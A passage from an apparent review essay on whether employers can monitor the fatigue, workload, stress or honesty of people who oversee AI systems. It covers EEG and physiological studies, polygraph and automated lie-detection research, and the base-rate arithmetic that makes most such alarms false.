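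None of these studies tested whether arousal predicts mistakes, which matters more to an employer than whether arousal matches what people say they feel. A controller could say she is calm while her heart races and her work suffers. But the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the only direct comparison so far with missed AI errors, found no reliable link between smartwatch measures and the defects people missed. An employer therefore has no good basis for acting on an individual overseer's stress score.

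### Detecting a heavy workload

Mental workload is easier to study because researchers can control it. They can add aircraft to an air traffic controller's screen and check whether the signal changes. The measurement also has a clear use in adaptive automation, in which a machine takes on more of the work when the operator has too much to do and hands it back when the workload falls.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) built such a system for air traffic control, described in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*. They tested it on 12 students finishing three years of training at France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each wore an EEG cap and directed simulated traffic on a realistic radar display.

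The researchers first trained the system to recognise a heavy workload from each student's brain activity, using three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order. Both began with five minutes of easy traffic and ended with five minutes of hard traffic. The traffic changed gradually in between, and the researchers left that period out of the analysis. In one scenario, the system could change the display whenever the student's estimated workload crossed a threshold. In the other, it estimated workload but didn't change the display.

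The changes were modest, and the system never took control of an aircraft. When workload was high, it hid non-critical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. It also highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision warnings more noticeable with an animated box.

The system switched on mostly during the hard traffic and stayed off when workload was below the threshold. It also reduced the students' workload, as intended. This is better evidence than a high accuracy score alone, because the researchers tested the whole sequence from signal to intervention.

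However, the traffic itself differed between the hard and easy periods, and the computer already had a count of the aircraft in the sector. A simple rule based on that count might have switched the display at about the same times without an EEG cap. To show that brain signals add useful information, researchers would need to give controllers the same traffic and test whether the system can identify those who are struggling. Lower workload also doesn't necessarily mean better control. A student may feel less burdened because the display has hidden something she needed to see.

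Researchers had high hopes for this technology long before the Toulouse experiment. Aricò and colleagues quote a prediction from 20 years earlier that its effective use "may require years of effort and considerable maturation in technology." They thought advances in reading brain signals might now make that possible. But in 2025, Grzeszczuk and colleagues reported that monitoring of controllers was still in testing.

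Practicality is one obstacle. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider how sailors on a submarine could oversee an AI system that investigates cyberattacks. They note that laboratory systems have estimated mental load with better than 90% accuracy, but only with eye trackers and sensors on the body. They think this equipment is too invasive or fragile for a submarine's watch floor, and prefer to estimate the crew's load from what the submarine is doing.

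### Eleven aviators awake for 34 hours

People at work often face a heavy workload when they are already tired, but most experiments study only workload or only fatigue. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which wants future helicopters to give crews more automated help when performance is about to slip, studied both together. For *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) kept 11 experienced Army helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours, although one withdrew midway. The pilots repeated tasks ranging from simple attention tests to flights in a full-motion simulator while sensors recorded their heart, eye and brain activity.

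The researchers recorded body signals in five tasks, and four of these had easier and harder versions. The table compares what earlier studies had led them to expect with how often each measure changed:

| Measure | Expected with fatigue | Expected with high workload | Tasks where fatigue changed it | Tasks where workload changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Up | Up | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
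| Heart rate variability | Down | Down | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Pupil size | Down | Up | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Blinks | Up | Down | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Alpha waves towards the back of the head | Down | Down | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

Fatigue clearly affected the pilots' bodies. It shrank their pupils in every task, by about 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres in one that required them to do several things at once. Workload had much less physical effect. Harder versions of that multitasking test had a large effect on the pilots' performance and on their own ratings of how busy they were, but only a small one on heart rate variability and alpha brain waves.

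Researchers often express such effects as a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning the factor explains more of the variation left after accounting for other influences. In the multitasking test, the effect of workload was 0.76 on the pilots' own ratings and 0.71 on overall performance, but 0.12 on alpha waves and 0.06 on heart rate variability. Kelley and colleagues conclude that performance was the most reliable sign of workload and fatigue, that people's own ratings captured workload best, and that bodily measures were mainly sensitive to fatigue.

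These results may understate what sensors can do. Engine trouble and an engine fire were supposed to make some of the simulated flights demanding, but in the first session the pilots rated the workload of those flights at only 31 out of 100, compared with 22 for the easier ones. Many of the analyses also averaged signals over a whole task, which could hide a short burst of overload. The researchers are now analysing how the signals changed from moment to moment.

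In other ways, the experiment made detection easier than it would be on a real shift. The pilots had no caffeine from 16 hours before the experiment until it ended, and the study excluded nicotine users. Staff monitored the sensors and adjusted or reapplied them when necessary, which nobody could do during a mission. But the brightness of the monitors kept the pilots' pupils small in at least one task, and the researchers suggest that lighting may have hidden some effects of workload.

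The table also shows why fatigue and a heavy workload are harder to identify when they occur together. Fatigue should shrink a pilot's pupils and a heavy workload should widen them, so in a tired, overloaded pilot the two effects might cancel out. Both conditions should raise heart rate, so a high reading wouldn't show which one is responsible. But during the multitasking test, the pilots' heart rates fell by about 7 beats a minute between the evening and the small hours. The body clock may explain this, since hearts normally slow at night.

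Kelley and colleagues argue that monitoring research can now move into more realistic settings. Their argument is reasonable for fatigue, which had consistent effects even though the researchers didn't control the pilots' food or light exposure, but it is weaker for workload. The researchers acknowledge that specificity "has yet to be fully examined" for any of the measures, so nobody knows how often a system based on them would flag a pilot who was coping well.

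The two experiments support using body signals to study workload, for example to compare two radar display designs, but not relying on them to decide when a particular overseer has too much to do. The Toulouse system could distinguish easy traffic from hard in students it had been calibrated on the same day, but the Army's sensors often missed differences that were obvious from the pilots' performance and ratings.

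### The right amount of stress

Even a perfect measure of stress or workload would leave a supervisor unsure what to do, because some of both is useful. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which dates from 1908 experiments on mice, performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and declines above or below it. The law is a rough guide because the best level depends on the person and the task. Conklin and colleagues similarly report that moderate stress helps performance and overwhelming stress harms it. Acute stress can narrow people's attention so much that they miss a real warning at the edge of the screen.

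Grzeszczuk and colleagues include a former air traffic controller who worked at his country's busiest airport. In his experience, the job is less uniformly intense than people imagine, with orderly periods that can quickly turn into peaks. A controller's heart rate should rise during a peak, so an alarm that sounded at every rise would interrupt her when she was concentrating hardest.

A reading that suggests an overseer is calm can also be misleading. In the last of the Army's simulated flights, the pilots were worst at keeping to their assigned airspeed when the workload was low, and researchers saw some of them nodding off. Similarly, someone approving a coding agent's requests could have a steady heart rate and a light workload because she has stopped reading them.

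Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), a group that included some of the Toulouse researchers, aimed to use brain signals to keep controllers involved when a highly automated system does most of the work, in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. Disengaged controllers need more to do and overloaded ones need less, so a system that confuses the two could hide alerts from someone who is already paying too little attention, or add work for someone who can't keep up.

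## Can a system tell when an overseer is lying?

Sleepiness and overload affect people's bodies whether or not they try to hide them. Lying is harder to detect because liars can choose their words and manner so that they are believed. Psychologists have looked for signs of lying for decades and have found only weak ones. Software that combines many weak signs does better than chance in experiments, but often does much worse with new people or a new kind of lie. The experiments have mostly used students, game-show guests, defendants and hotel reviews, so the results may not apply to people who oversee AI.

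### What an overseer might lie about

The most ordinary lie would be claiming to have checked something. A developer might write "reviewed, looks good" under code she never opened. She could also mislead her team without writing anything false, by describing the two files she read and not mentioning the ten she skipped. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) compares seven theories of deception. One of them, information manipulation theory, predicts that omission is the most common way to deceive.

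An overseer might also lie about being fit for work. An air traffic controller who slept for three hours but needs the overtime may tell his supervisor that he feels fine. A three-minute reaction test at the start of the shift would give her some evidence of his alertness without her having to detect the lie.

The most serious lie would be about outside pressure. Someone could bribe or threaten a reviewer into approving a dangerous AI system. She would then have to pretend that the decision was her own, and she might well be frightened while doing so. But an innocent reviewer may be just as frightened when her employer asks whether she has taken a bribe. A log can show which files a developer opened, but there may be no record of a threat.

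### No sign belongs to lying alone

Most lie detectors assume that lying causes a mental state such as fear, guilt or hard thinking, and that this state causes a visible or measurable change from which the lie can be inferred. Neither assumption is reliable. Liars can be calm, and fear or hard thinking can also occur in someone who is telling the truth.

The psychologist Paul Ekman, who helped create the system for coding facial movements, gave the best-known account of the first link. He and Wallace Friesen argued in 1969 that people telling high-stakes lies "leak" the feelings they are trying to hide. Ekman later stressed that such leaks are ambiguous and that many inferences of deception are mistaken. According to Markowitz and Levine, a survey found that deception researchers now think little of leakage as a way to identify lies.

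Bella DePaulo and her colleagues instead see lying as a routine part of social life, which people mostly do spontaneously and without much anxiety or guilt. A developer typing "looks good" for the fortieth time that week probably feels very little, so a system would have little emotion to detect.

People are bad at spotting lies without help. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies (their sensitivity) and mistook 39% of the truths for lies (their false-alarm rate).

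People do have some ability to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo put it at about 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that reviewers have measured in social psychology. But as with facial expressions and feelings, an effect that is respectable in research is far too weak for judging one person at one moment.

The judges in these studies assessed strangers after a brief encounter. A team leader who has worked beside a reviewer for years might do better, but Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the two people already knew each other. They found that accuracy varied little from one study to another, and *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) adds that individuals barely differ in how well they detect lies. An employer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by finding someone unusually good at detecting lies.

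Even the 54% depends on the proportion of lies in the experiments. Researchers usually show people equal numbers of lies and truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using Bond and DePaulo's data. A manager who believed every statement would score 50% in such an experiment. If only 5% of her reviewers' statements were lies, she would be right 95% of the time at work without detecting any of the lies.

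### Weak cues that look strong

People around the world believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo suggest that this stereotype harms honest people when a lot depends on their being believed, because worrying about whether they will be believed produces the same signs. Their results fit this idea, since people who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive. An overseer defending her job after an accident could therefore look deceptive even if she were telling the truth.

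In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and her colleagues combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible cues to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. But many behaviours had only a weak link to lying, or no discernible one. The cues were stronger when people badly wanted to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake, so serious lies may be easier to detect than trivial ones.

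*Why do lie-catchers fail?* tested whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong cues, which training could help with, or because liars and truth tellers differ very little in their behaviour. The evidence favoured the second explanation, so even someone who knew all the right cues would have little to work with.

Some cues may also seem strong only because of which results get published. Suppose that liars blink exactly as often as truth tellers, and that many laboratories each compare 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. About one laboratory in 20 will find a statistically significant difference by chance. With so few people, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so blinking will look like a strong cue in those studies. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will conclude that blinking is a sign of lying. *Lessons From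 Pinocchio* used simulations to examine this problem and concluded that many published estimates may be greatly inflated.

Combining several cues doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues analysed public appeals, including some by people later found to be murderers. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together distinguished honest from dishonest appeals with 90% accuracy. The combination failed when ten Brinke tried it on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. An employer told that a product is 90% accurate should ask whether anyone has tested it on new cases.

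### How a polygraph test works

The polygraph is the oldest lie detection technology still in wide use, and researchers have studied it for decades. It records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* points out that the machine does not detect lies. An examiner infers whether the person is lying by comparing how strongly they react to different questions.

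Suppose a hospital finds that somebody signed off 30 head scans on Tuesday night without opening them, and it suspects one radiologist. An examiner asks her, "Did you sign off scans on Tuesday without opening them?" He also asks comparison questions that would make almost anyone a little uncomfortable, such as "Have you ever misled a colleague?" If she is guilty, he expects her to react more strongly to the question about Tuesday. If she is innocent, he expects her to react at least as strongly to the comparison questions.

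But an innocent radiologist also knows which question could end her career. Her heart may race at the mention of Tuesday because she fears that nobody will believe her, and the polygraph would record much the same change as if she were guilty.

The most thorough assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee at the request of the US Energy Department. The committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, and most used volunteers who had committed a mock crime. The committee concluded that in people untrained in beating the test, the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection."

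It also said that these studies almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Laboratory volunteers have little to lose, and conditions vary less than in real investigations. Studies of real cases have a different weakness, because the examiner may already know the evidence and the test can influence how the case ends. If a suspect fails the test and then confesses under questioning, researchers can count the test as correct. If an innocent suspect fails and nobody finds the culprit, the mistake may never enter the data.

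The committee was firmest about screening, in which an employer tests staff without suspecting anyone of a particular act. It found no justification for applying results from tests about specific incidents to screening. "Do you always check scans properly?" lacks the clear answer of a question like "Did you open these scans on Tuesday?", and two equally careful radiologists might react to it very differently. One may remember the day she hurried through the last few scans, while the other gives the question no thought. Researchers would also struggle to score the test, because nobody could be certain which radiologist had answered truthfully.

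An employer monitoring overseers would mostly be screening them, and few would be lying about anything serious. The committee's worked example of 10,000 employees shows that when liars are rare, the trade-off between missing spies and falsely accusing honest people becomes much worse. People can also deliberately change the bodily responses a polygraph records, so the most determined liars may be the hardest to catch.

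Lie detectors may wrongly flag some groups of honest people more often than others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that look deceptive, as may truthful people whom others already believe to be guilty. If managers trust foreign-born reviewers less than their colleagues, for example, honest foreign-born reviewers could react this way during a polygraph, and the results would look like physical evidence that the managers were right. The council could not estimate how often this happens, because researchers know little about how such factors affect real tests.

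### The profession's reply

Polygraph examiners think the committee was too harsh. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracy between 80% and 98%. It accepts that most of this work concerned specific incidents and that there is little evidence on screening, which it blames on a lack of research funding. It also argues that the conditions of a real examination are very hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Because screening uses the same bodily measures as specific-incident tests and may rest on the same psychology, the association sees no reason to expect it to be substantially less accurate.

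The association is right that a mock crime is a poor imitation of a real one. Examiners argue that the polygraph is more accurate in practice because real suspects care more and so react more strongly. But innocent people also have more at stake in a real case, and the National Research Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence that higher stakes make the test more accurate. The argument about screening is weaker, because a vague question can produce a different reaction from a precise one even when the sensors are the same.

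The committee agreed that fear of the polygraph probably deters some wrongdoing and prompts some confessions, but this effect depends on people believing in the test rather than on its accuracy. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a working polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. An employer who relied on this effect would have to keep overseers believing in a test that the evidence doesn't support. Managers might come to believe in it too, and the committee worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other safeguards.

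The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had started screening its staff with polygraphs in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Congress soon expanded the programme, over the objections of many laboratory scientists. In October 2006, three years after the report, the department stopped screening people without a specific cause. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people, down from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000. The new rules still count selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation as a cause, so the department can still test people chosen at random. Under the same rules, the department also cannot deny anyone access to information or programmes solely because of a polygraph result.

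### Looking for lies in text

Overseers produce a lot of writing, including review comments, incident reports and handover notes. Software can analyse this writing without sensors and process thousands of statements at once. To detect lies in text, researchers collect true and false statements, turn each one into numbers and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The numbers may be counts of certain kinds of words or may come from a language model.

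Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this work. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models and pooled the results of 3,653 of those models. Average accuracy was 74.4% on an equal mix of lies and truths, far better than the 54% that people manage, although the two figures come from different sets of statements.

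The researchers describe this as a ceiling because quite different methods reach roughly the same accuracy. Trained people who score a statement for features such as sensory detail reach about 70%. Interviewers who make the task more mentally demanding reach about 71%, compared with 56% for ordinary questioning. Loconte and colleagues also warn that researchers have often tested manual methods on the same small samples they used to develop them, which inflates the results.

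The 74.4% is an average over studies of very uneven quality. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. In another 38%, they told some participants to lie and others to be honest but couldn't check that everyone complied. In about a quarter, they inferred who was lying from evidence such as a court's verdict or a human reader's opinion. A model trained on readers' opinions learns what sounds dishonest to people, who are bad at detecting lies.

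The most common subject was fake reviews, at 42% of the reports. Seventy-four reports used the same collection of hotel reviews, with real ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A model could do well by learning to tell holidaymakers from paid workers, without learning anything about lies. Similarly, if a company trained a detector on the careful notes of its best reviewers and the notes of a few it had caught cheating, the detector might learn to recognise those few people's style.

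Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset, which is the obvious way to expose this problem. Accuracy was modestly lower in these tests, by up to 4.7 percentage points on average, but some models did no better than chance on a new subject, for example when researchers trained them on lies about opinions and tested them on lies about future plans.

Larger language models have not detected lies more accurately than smaller ones. Loconte and colleagues found that models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further on examples of lies, did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, while large language models did 1.2 points worse. Researchers had mostly asked the large models for a verdict without further training, so the comparison doesn't show how well a specially trained one could do. It also covers only studies found by March 2025, when the searches ended.

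Markowitz and Levine tested four newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from five published collections: denials of cheating, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and full interview transcripts.

 

Markowitz and Levine tested whether expert guidance would make the models more accurate. In half of the tests, a model could look up passages from the main works on one of the seven theories of deception before giving its verdict. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.5% of the time with this help and 54.6% without it, about the same as people.

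The choice of theory did change how often the models labelled statements true. They labelled 88.1% true when given truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other. The figure fell to 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable detail as suspicious. An employer could therefore make the same software label most statements true or most false by changing the theory it is given, without making it any better at detecting lies.

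A more capable model might notice contradictions that these four missed. But a reviewer can write "reviewed, no issues" without opening the file, and no model, however capable, could tell from those words alone whether she had opened it. The verifiability approach does suggest a useful habit of asking overseers for details that someone can check. If a reviewer writes that she entered a refund and the balance came out wrong, a colleague can look in the test log.

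### Looking for lies on video

Video adds the face and voice, and some published accuracy figures are very high. *GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.4% accuracy on 121 clips from real court trials, but the same system did little better than guessing on two larger collections of Chinese recordings, with an AUC of about 0.60.

A system could score well on the trial clips without learning to detect lies. The clips show only 56 people, and the researchers held out one clip at a time, so the system could often train on other clips of the same person. It might learn that a particular defendant is a liar instead of learning signs of lying. Zhang and colleagues tried to make their system ignore who was speaking, and found this especially important on the trial clips. The labels are also uncertain, because they come mainly from verdicts. If a court wrongly convicts someone who told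 the truth, the dataset records an honest statement as a lie.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, tested a system that lists the facial and vocal cues it has used and then gives a verdict. They also collected clips from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two impostors and one honest contestant all claim the same profession. The table compares both systems with a program that ignores the video and always gives whichever answer is more common in the collection:

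| System | Recordings | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Courtroom trials | 93.4% | 50.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese recordings, low stakes | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese conversations, high stakes | 64.2% | 65.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Game-show stories, after training on similar clips | 73.2% | 53.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Game-show stories, after training on laboratory lies | 63.5% | 53.7% |
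| Huang and colleagues | *To Tell the Truth*, same country | 62.6% | 66.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | *To Tell the Truth*, different country | 57.7% | 66.7% |

Three of the seven results are worse than that of the program that ignores the video, which shows how little an accuracy figure means unless readers know what share of the statements tested were lies. The systems behind those three results may still have learned something, since a system can tend to give liars higher scores and still choose its threshold badly.

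Huang and colleagues' system also lost about ten points on the game-show stories when it had trained only on laboratory lies. Across three such tests on unfamiliar collections, it averaged 60.1%, compared with about 53% for two older methods. That is progress, but an employer would also be using the system on unfamiliar material. The list of cues could make errors more harmful, because a manager may find a wrong verdict more convincing when it comes with a fluent description of someone's tense jaw and hesitant voice.

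Public competitions give a better idea of the state of the art, because the organisers check the entries themselves. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 21 teams entered systems meant to work across different collections of recordings, and the best reached 62.4%. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's competition, in which 18 teams took part and the winner reached 71.4%. The winning system turned measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them.

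The runner-up was 57.6% accurate, almost 14 points behind the winner, and scored only 7.7 out of 100 for finding lies. These figures imply that it correctly identified lies in less than 2% of all the clips, so it must have called nearly everything true. The winner's lead is impressive, but someone needs to repeat the result on other recordings before anyone relies on it.

The material also differs greatly from what people say in a control room. In one example from the competition, a guest on a British comedy show claims to have passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna, and the opposing team has to guess whether the story is true. Guests on such shows are performing and gain by making true stories sound false, whereas a radiologist explaining why she overruled an AI tool has no such reason to be entertaining.

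Faces seem to be the least useful part of a recording for detecting lies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained the same kind of network on different parts of 320 laboratory videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, sometimes dishonestly. Accuracy was 65.9% from the transcript, 62.2% from the voice and 55.2% from the picture. Bond and DePaulo found that people also judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them.

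Miah and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely with the kind of lie. Given a few examples, GPT-4o was correct about 80% of the time on trial transcripts but only 56% of the time on the laboratory lies. The trials include famous cases such as that of Jodi Arias, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect information about some of them in the model's training data.

### Airports and borders

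From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained airport officers to watch passengers for behaviour that might reveal stress, fear or deception, and to pick some out for extra screening. By 2013 it had spent about $900 million on the programme. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the TSA to limit further funding because there was no good evidence that the method worked. The TSA revised its list of suspicious behaviours, but in 2017 the auditors reported that the TSA lacked valid evidence for 28 of the remaining 36.

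The TSA had Bond and DePaulo's review in its files. A copy that the American Civil Liberties Union has put online bears the agency's document numbers. The programme's officers also had no reliable way to learn from their mistakes. If they searched a nervous passenger and found nothing, they did not find out whether the passenger had lied, and nobody followed up most of the passengers they let through.

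The European Union funded an automated lie detector, iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their small facial movements for signs of lying. The developers reported an accuracy of about 75% in an early experiment with 32 people. The volunteers had lied because the researchers asked them to, and they had nothing to lose if caught, unlike a smuggler or a reviewer who has taken a bribe. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it classified four of her 16 answers as false.

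## How many false alarms would such monitoring raise?

A border lie detector such as iBorderCtrl would question huge numbers of travellers, nearly all of them honest. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is lying about something serious, and the system judges liars and honest people correctly 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy its developers reported. For every 1,000 travellers, it would wrongly flag about 250 and have a 75% chance of catching the liar. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) raises this problem in its critique of the project.

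An employer who monitors overseers would have the same problem. The number of false alarms depends on how accurate the detector is and how often it checks people, but the share of alarms that are correct depends most of all on how common fatigue, stress or deception is among the overseers.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The share of alarms that are correct, or positive predictive value, follows from three numbers:

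positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all people who have the state and trigger an alarm. The bottom line adds the share who trigger an alarm without having the state.

The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph screening. If the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the spies, the test also fails about 16% of the loyal employees. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or 0.5%. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but let more spies through:

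| Share of spies caught | Employees who fail | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,606 | 8 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 345 | 5 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 41 | 2 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the strictest setting, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but a manager who declared everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. One employee in 1,000 is a spy, and among those who pass at the strictest setting, the figure is still about one in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that US security officials widely believed that passing a polygraph "cleared" a person. The council thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI for years, could easily have passed several such tests. It calculated that a screening programme that flags only 1% of staff would catch 30% of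 serious violators if the test had an AUC of 0.90, and 13% if the AUC were 0.80.

### The same detector for a more common problem

Few overseers take bribes, but many are tired at 4 a.m. The next table applies the same detector, with 80% sensitivity and a 16% false-alarm rate, to groups of 10,000 people:

| People who have the state | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
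| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 1,584 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 1,440 | 36% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,400 | 1,120 | 68% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

The bottom row matches another National Research Council example, a group of criminal suspects half of whom are guilty. An instrument that is useful for finding tired people on a night shift can therefore be useless for finding the one reviewer in 1,000 who has taken a bribe.

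By the National Research Council's figures, the number of false alarms per correct one depends more on how rare the state is than on how good the detector is. When 10% of people have the state, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 raises about two false alarms for each correct one, and a detector with an AUC of 0.70 raises about six. When only one person in 1,000 has it, the figures are about 200 and more than 600.

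How common fatigue is depends on the threshold an employer sets. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes a study in which Mollicone and colleagues predicted the fatigue of 106 truck drivers from their sleep patterns. One point on their scale was equivalent to one lapse on the psychomotor vigilance test. Scores were at least 5.9 in half of all driving hours, at least 12.8 in 5%, and above 16.5 in 1%. If impairment begins at 5.9, 83% of alarms from the detector in the table are correct. If it begins at 12.8, 21% are correct, and if it begins above 16.5, about 5% are.

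This comparison slightly understates the detector's performance, because severe fatigue should be easier to catch than mild fatigue. Many of the "false" alarms would also involve moderately tired drivers. Hard braking became 7.8% more frequent with each point on the scale, which gives no obvious cutoff for counting a driver as fatigued.

Data from real vehicles suggest that even drowsiness alarms can be mostly false. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 25,000 six-second clips from 4,851 freight vehicles. In each case, software in the vehicle had raised an alarm after detecting signs such as yawning or frequent eye closure. The researchers classified the clips using expert judgement and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, and found no fatigue in 2,065 of the roughly 2,500 clips set aside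 for testing. If those clips are typical, more than 80% of the alarms were false, although six seconds of video may be too little to show that someone is tired.

### Checking every ten minutes

The employees in the spy example each take one test, but a camera system in a control room would assess people every few minutes, and each assessment could raise a false alarm.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags an alert controller in 1% of ten-minute windows. An eight-hour shift has 48 windows. If errors in different windows are independent, her chance of at least one false alarm per shift is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38%. With the 16% false-alarm rate from the spy example, she would average nearly eight false alarms per shift. To keep her chance of any false alarm down to 1% per shift, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 4,800.

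An employer who uses several detectors and responds to an alarm from any of them has the same difficulty. If separate detectors for face, voice and heart rate each wrongly flag 5% of people, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 14%. The National Research Council notes that combining tests this way also catches more real cases. Repeated checks can too. A detector that catches an impaired controller in only 40% of windows has a 78% chance of catching her at least once in half an hour, if its misses are independent.

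In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A controller with heavy eyelids or reflective glasses may trigger one false alarm after another while her colleagues trigger none. If 100 alert controllers have an average false-alarm rate of 1% per window, they will get about 48 false alarms per shift between them, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, about 38 controllers will get at least one. At the other extreme, one controller gets all 48 and the other 99 get none. The 38% figure then overstates the risk for most controllers, but the one affected may have the same problem on every shift.

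This also affects whether a second alarm confirms the first. If errors were independent, a given pair of consecutive windows would both produce false alarms only once in 10,000 times. But if the software mistakes someone's normal eyelids for sleepiness, a second alarm is almost certain to follow the first and adds no evidence.

Frequent checks also lower the base rate. Suppose that 10% of overseers become impaired during an eight-hour shift, each for one hour. Overseers would then be impaired in 1.25% of ten-minute windows. With 80% sensitivity and a 16% false-alarm rate in each window, only 6% of alarms would be correct, compared with 36% if the same people were impaired for the whole shift. An employer therefore needs to know how long overseers stay impaired, as well as how many become impaired.

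### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Whether 36% is good enough depends on what happens after the alarm. Doctors have a similar problem when a test suggests but doesn't prove that a patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's solution, which is to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good, and to treat anyone whose probability is higher.

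Let p be the probability that an overseer is impaired, B the benefit of acting if she is, and H the harm of acting if she isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H ÷ (H + B). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment.

Suppose a short break for a tired controller does nine times as much good as a needless break does harm. A break is then worthwhile if the chance that the controller is tired exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so an alarm that is right 36% of the time easily justifies one. If breaks restore alertness only half the time, the benefit falls to 4.5 times the harm and the threshold rises to about 18%, which is still below 36%.

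An accusation of lying needs far better evidence. Suppose that accusing an honest reviewer does 19 times as much harm as catching a liar does good. An accusation then does more good than harm only if the chance that the reviewer is lying is above 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%. No setting in the spy example comes close to that. Even among the criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty, only 83% of alarms were correct at the most sensitive setting. The strictest setting would raise that to 98%, but it would miss 80% of the guilty.

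The National Research Council argues that falsely accusing existing staff does much more harm than falsely accusing job applicants, because the employer may lose skills that people can learn only on the job, and colleagues' morale may suffer. A hospital, for example, would find an experienced radiologist harder to replace than an applicant it had never trained.

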